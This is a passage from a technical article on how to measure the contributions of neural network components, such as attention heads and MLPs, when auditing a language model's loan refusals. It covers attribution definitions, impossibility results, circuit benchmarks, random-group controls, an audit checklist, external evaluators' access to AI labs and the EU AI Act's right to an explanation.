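| Shapley value, B held off | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
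| Shapley value, B free | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Covariance share over many applications | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When B is held off, five definitions give A, B and C contributions of 4, 0 and 2, because the rest of the score is a plain sum. When B can respond, A's contribution is 0, 2 or 4, depending on the definition. C doesn't interact with anything, and its contribution is 2 in every row that measures a contribution to this one score.

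### Different questions and estimation error

Every number in the toy table is exact, so its disagreements come from the different questions behind the definitions, not from mistakes.

Estimation error is the gap between a method's result and the quantity it is meant to estimate. In the earlier example of a saturated attention head, attribution patching gave −0.015 when the true change was −0.4975. An auditor can recognise this kind of error because more computation reduces it. Sampling more orders brings A's estimated Shapley value closer to 2, but the estimate will not converge to 4, because 4 is the value of a different quantity.

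Sarpong and Commey write that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed. This is true of projection and ablation, but when attribution patching and patching disagree, patching is correct because it is the exact measurement that attribution patching approximates.

Analysts of input features had run into such disagreements earlier. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan denial in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the denial and another counted it against. Nearly all the interviewees thought score sizes could not be compared between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

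Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets. For a neural network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Estimation error probably explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers ran the sampling methods to convergence or with far more samples than usual.

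The pattern on the criminal records also suggests that the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input. The first pair disagreed with the second, as one would expect, because the first measures sensitivity to a small change and the second measures contribution relative to a reference. In a follow-up survey, 86% of practitioners' responses about resolving disagreements were arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or some form of "I don't know".

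Methods for scoring components also disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored attention heads and MLPs with two fast approximations of patching: attribution patching with integrated gradients, and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves total credit from layer to layer. On the same example, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Since both methods approximate the same measurement, at least part of this disagreement must be estimation error.

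### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

Suppose someone has only a list of attributions and wants to infer how the model would respond to a small change in one feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large class of methods, including integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP, no way of reading the list can guarantee better results than random guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

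- The method is complete, so the attributions sum to the output minus the average output over a baseline distribution, which can be a single reference point.
- The method is linear. Here this means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.
- The set of possible models is moderately rich. It is enough that it contains piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can easily represent.
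- The baseline is not confined to the small neighbourhood in which the change takes place.

A test in this setting is any rule that takes the attributions and answers a yes-or-no question about the model's local behaviour, for example whether a slightly lower income would raise the score. Its sensitivity is the rate at which it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

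sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which is what a coin toss achieves.

Complete and linear attributions can't always show whether a small change in a feature raises or lowers the output. Suppose a feature x has a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. In one model, the feature's function is 4x. In another, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 6 at x = 0.9, then falls to 4 at x = 1. Both functions go from 0 to 4, so any complete and linear method gives the feature a contribution of 4 in both models, whatever functions of other features the model adds. But lowering x from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output by 0.4 in the first model and raises it by 2 in the second. A rule based only on the attributions must give the same answer for both. If the baseline is a distribution, the two functions must also have the same average over it, which is possible if the second function has a different shape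 elsewhere.

The gradient at x = 1 does distinguish the models, because it is 4 in one and −20 in the other. The gradient is therefore the better tool for sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend the more direct approach of defining the question concretely and evaluating the model repeatedly at changed inputs. In their experiments, integrated gradients and SHAP often did little better than random guessing at such questions.

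The result concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it does not show that most trained networks bend sharply near most inputs. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since integrated gradients satisfy both, although some later papers describe the result as showing otherwise.

### Does the theorem apply to components?

Zhang and colleagues argue that feature and component attribution use the same techniques and differ mainly in what they assign scores to. Before applying the theorem to components, however, the auditor has to recheck its conditions for the function that maps component outputs to the score.

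The conditions plausibly hold for the heads of one layer when all later layers are free to respond. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are complete and linear for this function. A reference of zero, or the output on another prompt, is usually far from the small change in question. The function can also change slope. The second model in the example is 6.67x minus 26.67 times the amount by which x exceeds 0.9. A transformer could compute this by passing x along the residual stream and having one later neuron switch on at 0.9. A head's integrated gradient of 4 therefore doesn't determine what would happen if the auditor reduced the head's output by a tenth.

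The theorem doesn't apply to direct effects with σ frozen, because the score is then a known linear function of the component outputs and the set of possible functions isn't rich. For example, a projection of 4 correctly predicts that scaling the component down by a tenth lowers the score by 0.4.

Switching from a complete method to ablation doesn't distinguish the models either, because setting x to 0 lowers the output by 4 in both. The ablation effect correctly predicts the change in output at the reference, but it doesn't determine how either model responds to smaller changes in x. An auditor with the weights can run the model with the smaller change, so the theorem matters more to a regulator or applicant who sees only the table of contributions.

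*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. Suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio are interchangeable in the training data, and that different random seeds produce one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the ratio. A stable and complete ranking must place the same feature higher for both models, so it is wrong about one of them. The proof checker Lean has verified this argument.

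Averaging attributions over many retrained models gives a stable result, but it leaves highly correlated features tied, much as LMG splits credit equally between two nearly identical predictors. Stability may be the wrong requirement for a single applicant. One particular model refused the loan, and a faithful account of that model is correct even if another random seed would have produced a different one. Stability matters more to a bank that retrains every quarter and expects its published reasons to stay the same. Components are also hard to compare across retrained models, because a head in one model has no obvious counterpart in the next.

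### Keeping and removing the top-ranked parts

Since axioms don't settle which definition to use, researchers also test attributions experimentally. They rank the components, replace all but the highest-ranked ones, and measure how much of the score remains. Or they remove the highest-ranked ones and measure how far the score falls.

These two tests can favour different methods. Here is what happens in the toy model, with zero as the replacement and B free to respond:

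| Ranking | Top component | Score if only it remains | Score if it is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | A | 4 | 6 |
| Single ablation | C | 2 | 4 |

Projection does better when the test keeps only the top component, because A alone retains two thirds of the score. If the test removes that component instead, single ablation does better, because B compensates for the loss of A.

The standard test for language models is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced with four models and four tasks. A method scores the model's components or the connections between them, and the benchmark keeps the best-scoring fraction, from 0.1% upwards. Everything else takes the values it has on a matched prompt. If m is the difference between two logits, the faithfulness of the circuit that remains is

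(m with the circuit − m with nothing kept) / (m with the full model − m with nothing kept).

Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size and derive two measures. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best.

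The table gives some of their results for methods that score connections. The first two columns show CMD on the indirect-object task. The last column shows the probability that a connection in a known circuit outranks one outside it, in a model they trained to contain that circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
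| Attribution patching, matched prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Exact patching has no approximation error, but it does badly in two of the three columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it measures each connection separately, while the test replaces many at once. Single ablation has the same weakness in the toy model when the test keeps the top component.

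The choice of reference has a large effect in GPT-2 small. Scores computed with a matched prompt give a CMD of 0.03, against 0.29 or 0.30 with a mean or optimal constant. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage, partly because the test itself replaces parts with their values on the matched prompt. In an artificial model with a known circuit, the mean and the optimal constant do slightly better than the matched prompt, and Information Flow Routes, which involve no intervention, match the method with integrated gradients. The differences are small and come from one model, but they suggest that part of the benchmark score reflects similarity to the test. A definition based on what components write can predict this kind of ablation badly without being wrong.

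### Better scores since 2025

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, averaging the scores of four methods raised CPR to 2.43, from 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs. Another team discarded connections whose contribution changed sign between samples of the training data. Combined with a better procedure for selecting connections, this lowered CMD to 0.01 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the same combination had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching.

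Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, published a method in September 2026 that learns the ranking directly. It gives each part a score, starting at zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of parts to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to k.
3. Run the model with each part's output mixed with its value on the matched prompt, in proportion to its weight.
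4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the original answer more strongly.

Because the circuit size keeps changing, one ranking has to work at every size. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single training step the scores are, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training can move the scores away from this starting point.

On the benchmark's hidden test set, Matryoshka attribution reached an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next-best method, and it led on every combination of model and task by 46 to 343%. This is a large advance by the benchmark's own measure. But 5.6 is a strange score for a measure of explanation, because a circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A much higher value means that the circuits' outputs favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model's do.

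A circuit's faithfulness can exceed 1 when it leaves out components that lower the score. If some heads add 10 to a score and others subtract 4, the model's score is 6. Keeping only the heads that add to it gives 10, or a faithfulness of 1.67. In an audit, such a circuit would omit every component that opposed the refusal. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding what helps a model perform a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including what works against the answer. The two metrics can rank methods in opposite orders. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring whole components with integrated gradients gave a better CPR than scoring connections the same way (1.87 against 1.05), but a worse CMD (0.33 against 0.14, where lower is better).

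Arora and colleagues acknowledge problems with CPR. Faithfulness values above 1 at some circuit sizes can offset failures at others, and large circuits account for most of the area. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because faithfulness climbs to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it. They add a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit still ranks the right answer above the alternative and gives small circuits more weight. Matryoshka attribution is less dominant on compactness, where it is either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

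They also point out that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover their method, because the method learns an order rather than contributions with a fixed sum, and optimizes the task directly. They are right, but this isn't evidence that the ranking can answer questions about small changes, which the benchmark doesn't test.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) extends direct logit attribution with a method that needs less computation. The method carries the chosen token's column of the unembedding matrix backwards through an approximately linear version of the model, which gives a direction for every point in the residual stream. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction at that point. The scores therefore include indirect effects, and the calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, with no matched prompt.

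Their tests on input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct use both kinds of removal. Disruption measures the probability of the correct answer after zeroing the top-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Recovery measures it after zeroing all the others. Subtracting disruption from recovery gives these totals:

| Method | Facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
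| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Mean attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The new method performs best on all three data sets, by a wide margin on two. More surprisingly, attention weights beat integrated gradients on all three, despite the well-known objections to them. The test suits the new method in one respect, because a dot product with a component's whole output implies a reference of zero, and the test replaces tokens with zeros. Jantsch and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for components as well, but these percentages cover only tokens.

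### One task, many circuits

A circuit can pass such a test without being the mechanism behind a decision. In the toy model, A and C together give a score of 6, and so do B and C. Both sets pass perfectly, even though B wrote nothing in the run under audit.

The same thing happens in trained models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one simple task, copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The extraction method removes connections one by one, starting with those whose loss matters least.

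Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. The difference between the circuits therefore doesn't show that the model handles the tokens differently. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeating the extraction with equally common tokens gave different circuits. When several connections can replace one another, small differences in the data determine which ones the procedure removes.

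Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two separate rules. The tests found two mechanisms in those models. Their negative result doesn't cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component. They recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

They also found that studies often overestimate circuits, because most evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components. Keeping only the connections the method selected lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit diagram with few connections may therefore score well because of many others that it omits.

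*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines two further properties of a circuit, its consistency across examples of a task and its specificity to that task. The study covers six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. A task's circuit consists of the parts that rank in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. Specificity is how much more accuracy a model loses on a task when the researchers zero that task's circuit than when they zero another task's.

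| | Attention heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

These figures are for attribution patching with integrated gradients. Relevance patching gives the same contrast, though its circuits of heads and MLPs are somewhat more specific, at 5.4 points. Learned features behaved much like neurons in the one model tested, although many researchers had hoped they would be a better unit.

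The circuits of heads and MLPs overlap because they consist largely of the same MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLPs and three heads were in the circuits of all six tasks. One of those heads attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. The attribution method affected which components were in a circuit more than the task did. Two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

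A list of the heads and MLPs that contribute to the loan assistant's refusals could therefore be much the same as the list for its approvals, or for adding two numbers. A list of neurons would probably be more specific to refusals, but the lists for two applicants might share few neurons.

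## Matching a definition to an audit claim

Words like "caused" or "responsible" in an audit report fit several definitions of contribution. Most findings about a component fall into four types of claim. Each type needs different evidence and can look well supported if the auditor uses the wrong definition.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Definitions that can wrongly support it |
|---|---|---|
| "This part wrote the answer" | Its projection in the actual run, and a check that later components didn't erase it | Length, Shapley value |
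| "The decision depended on this part" | Ablation or patching, with later components free to respond | Projection |
| "This part played no role" | Direct and total effects near zero, alone and with other parts removed | Single ablation |
| "This part accounts for 30% of refusals" | The fraction of refusals reversed without it, over many applications | Average share of the score |

### "This part wrote the answer"

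This claim is about the run that took place, so the main evidence is the component's projection onto the answer direction. In the toy model, this identifies A as the main contributor. Ranking by length would put C first, and the Shapley value with B free to respond would give credit to B, a backup that wrote nothing in that run.

Besides projecting the output, the auditor should measure how much of it remains in the final state, because a later component may have erased it, as happened to head L0H2 in GELU-4L. Comparing the refusal with approved applications also helps, because a head that writes the same amount on every application doesn't distinguish this applicant from the others.

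### "The decision depended on this part"

A claim that a decision depends on a component concerns what would have happened if the component had been different, so the auditor has to change the component and let later components respond. Projection would wrongly support this claim for A, because A wrote most of the score but the score stays at 6 without it.

A component can also affect the score without changing the decision. Removing C lowers the score from 6 to 4, but the model still answers "deny". It gives the same answer when any one component or any pair is removed. Removing A and B leaves a score of 2, and removing either other pair leaves 4. Only removing all three lowers the score to 0, where both answers are equally likely. "Removing C lowered the score from 6 to 4" is therefore a better finding than "the refusal depended on C".

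The auditor also has to report which reference the finding uses. For this claim, the head's output on an application with a higher income is a better reference than zeros, because it tests whether the refusal depended on the head's response to income. This is closer to what the applicant wants to know.

### "This part played no role"

Single ablation would wrongly support the claim that component A played no part in the decision, because A has a backup that compensates when A is removed. Projection onto the answer direction would wrongly support the same claim for a head that moves the income figure to the final token but writes nothing along that direction. A Shapley value of zero doesn't prove the claim either, since a component can raise the score when added to some sets of components and lower it by as much when added to others.

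The choice of metric can also hide a component's role. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ablated five heads in OLMoE 1B-7B that attend to the repeated name on the indirect-object task. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but the right name's lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 to 0.95 logits.

To support the claim that a component did not contribute to a decision, the auditor needs a direct effect and a total effect near zero, under more than one reference. The total effect must also stay near zero after the auditor removes components that might be masking it, which conditional co-ablation tests. Testing one head against every subset of ten possible partners takes about 2,000 runs, but no auditor can test every subset of a whole model's components. The strongest finding an auditor can usually report is therefore a bound, such as "none of the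 2,000 interventions we tried changed the score by more than 0.1".

The auditor also has to state whether the claim covers this decision or the model in general, since a backup such as B can be idle in one refusal and active in another.

### "This part accounts for 30% of refusals"

An auditor who says a component contributes 30% could mean that removing it would turn 30% of refusals into approvals, or that it accounts for 30% of the variance in scores. The head discussed earlier, which adds 3 to every score, accounts for none of the variance, but removing it would reverse most refusals.

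A component's average share of the score supports neither meaning. Suppose a head supplies 30% of the positive score in every refusal, and removing it doesn't change what the other components contribute. The remaining 70% is still positive, so removing the head reverses no refusals.

The percentages of refusals reversed by removing each component also don't necessarily sum to 100%. If two heads each write 4 towards "deny" and everything else contributes −5, the score is 3, and removing either head lowers it to −1, an approval. Each head then accounts for 100% of such refusals, and the two percentages sum to 200%. If everything else contributes −2 instead, removing either head leaves a score of 2, so neither accounts for any. An auditor shouldn't present these percentages as shares of a total, and should also count the approvals that turn into refusals.

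The percentage needs a margin of error because it comes from a sample. If removing a component reverses 60 of 500 refusals, the estimate is 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 15%. The interval accounts for random variation in which applications the auditor sampled, but not for later changes in who applies.

### Controls with matched random components

A large effect from ablating heads is weak evidence that the auditor chose the right ones unless ablating random heads does less damage. Xu ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared each chosen group with ten random groups, each with the same number of heads from the same layers and none of the chosen heads. The study covers four tasks in three models that use about a billion parameters per token.

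The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column is the gap between the chosen group and the random groups' average, divided by the random groups' standard deviation.

| Task and model | Chosen heads | Random heads | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Indirect object, Pythia 1B | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
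| Indirect object, OLMo 1B | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Next item in a sequence, OLMo 1B | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Xu counts a group as a cause only if its effect is at least three times the random average. This ratio is a poor measure when the average is close to zero. The first row has by far the largest ratio, but the second row's result stands out slightly more from its random groups. Reporting the gap between the effect and the random average, along with the spread of the random groups' effects, avoids this problem.

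The control is weak in the last row because all the chosen heads were in the first layer, where removing any five heads is destructive. Removing random heads from the same layer produced most of the same 81-point loss, so the loss is not decisive evidence about the chosen heads.

One random group is not enough for comparison. In OLMo 1B, a single random group drawn for the indirect-object task happened to raise accuracy by 5 points, which made the chosen heads look infinitely more important than random ones. With ten random groups, the ratio fell to 4.8. Ten is still few for an audit, because a chosen group no different from the random ones would rank first out of the eleven about 9% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 random groups, and 1% takes 99.

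Xu classifies each group of heads as a primary cause, a secondary cause, a correlate, an interferer or a null. Correlates attend to the right words but don't have the expected effect. In Pythia 1B, for example, removing the five heads that attended most selectively to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points. Interferers make the task harder. Removing five heads that seemed to look up which city a person lived in raised the same model's accuracy from 49% to 86%. So a head that attends to the income field might have had no effect on the refusal, or might even have made it less likely.

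Only one case in the study is clearly an interferer, and Xu drew the sharp lines between categories. More generally, the group with the largest effect on the indirect-object task was of a different type in each of the three models, so an auditor has to repeat the analysis when the bank replaces its model.

### A reporting checklist for components

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study of input attributions should report. Their checklist excludes research on a network's internal workings, but most items need only small changes to apply to components. The main addition is a statement of which other components may respond when the auditor changes one. Later components recalculate their outputs after such a change, whereas changing one field of an application leaves the other fields as they were. The matched random control is also new.

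Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a refusal depended on five attention heads that seem to carry the applicant's income to the final token. The checklist could look like this:

| Item | What to report for components | The loan audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and score | Model version, prompt template, target score, one decision or many | The deployed version; "deny" logit minus "approve" logit at the final token; one refusal |
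| 2. Unit | Size and grouping of parts; signed or absolute values | Five attention heads, singly and together; signed, in logits |
| 3. Reference | Zero, an average or another prompt | The heads' outputs on a copy of the application with a higher income, which the model approves |
| 4. Absence and response | How parts are replaced, and what may respond | Patching; all later components and σ recomputed; direct effects listed separately |
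| 5. Subsets or path | Which combinations were tested | All 31 nonempty subsets of the five heads |
| 6. Axioms | Which ones the reported numbers meet | Single effects don't sum to the joint effect; Shapley values from the same runs do |
| 7. Uncertainty | Approximation error, number of samples, spread | Exact patches, repeated with 20 versions of the reference application |
| 8. Sanity checks | Matched random components | 99 random groups of five heads from the same layers |
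| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Tests on new cases and small changes | The same heads tested on other refusals and with a reworded prompt |
| 10. Known failure modes | Those likely to apply here | Backups outside the five heads; income stated twice |

For item 8, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to recompute attributions after scrambling the model's weights or its training labels. Scrambling the weights tests whether the attribution method responds to what the model learned. An audit of components also needs the random groups, because scrambling the weights doesn't test whether the chosen heads matter more than others.

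The whole audit takes little compute. Each version of the reference application requires 31 patched runs for the subsets and 99 for the random groups, so 20 versions take 2,600 patched runs, plus 21 ordinary ones. Exact patching of one refusal has no sampling error. The uncertainty comes from the choice of reference, so the auditor reports the range over the 20 versions.

The auditor has to construct the reference carefully because input fields can depend on each other. In Sarpong and Commey's credit-risk example, income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. If the auditor raises the income but leaves the stated ratio unchanged, the application becomes inconsistent. If the auditor changes both, they have to report the result as a test of both fields.

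Suppose patching all five heads lowers the score from 6 to between −2 and −0.5, depending on the reference. Patching any single head never lowers it below 4, and patching a random group never lowers it below 5. The auditor can report that this refusal depended on what the five heads wrote as a group, compared with what they would have written for a higher income. The results don't show that each head was necessary, that the heads produced the refusal themselves, or that they explain other refusals.

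Another auditor who chose zeros as the reference might get different numbers. Sarpong and Commey treat this as a fault only if a researcher hides the reference or presents the result as the one true attribution. They suggest that when two methods disagree, an auditor should first check that both use the same score and unit, then that both use the same reference and treat absence the same way, and then how large each method's approximation error is. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks needs further explanation.

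Attributions can also be altered while the decisions stay the same, so an auditor needs to compute them independently.

### Who has the access to do this

Every measure in the loan audit requires reading the model's internal activations, and patching also requires changing them. A bank can do both if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers. If it uses a closed model through an interface that returns only text, its auditor depends on the developer or on outsiders given access by the developer.

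In late 2026, two developers began admitting outsiders on new terms, though to assess safety rather than loan decisions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

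METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

A component audit can still be useful with similar redactions, because most items on the checklist describe the measurement rather than the model. An assessor could withhold which heads were involved and still publish the type of reference, which parts of the model could respond to the change, the number of subsets tested and the results for random groups. Readers couldn't repeat the test, but they could judge what kind of claim the evidence supports.

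OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's work is the closest to component attribution. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyze model internals. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but they will also publish some findings.

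Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to the models' raw written reasoning, selected internal evaluations and many transcripts, but doesn't mention activations. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

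Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses their right to publicly explain the limits of their work. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

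For a component audit, the ability to run new interventions matters more than access to messages. The auditor also has to know that the tested model and prompt template are the ones in use. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement reported by EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### What an applicant can ask for

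Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions that organizations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so an applicant refused a loan could ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

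The article doesn't define "main elements" or prescribe a way to measure contribution. It concerns the system's role in the decision, so a bank could probably comply without measuring any component's contribution, and a list of attention heads would mean little to the applicant.

Component evidence is more useful for checking the explanation the bank gives. If the bank's letter says income was too low, raising the income in a copy of the application should lower the score. Patching can then test which components carried that change. If changing the income hardly moves the score but changing the Loan_ID moves it a lot, the letter gives the wrong reason, whichever definition of contribution the bank used.
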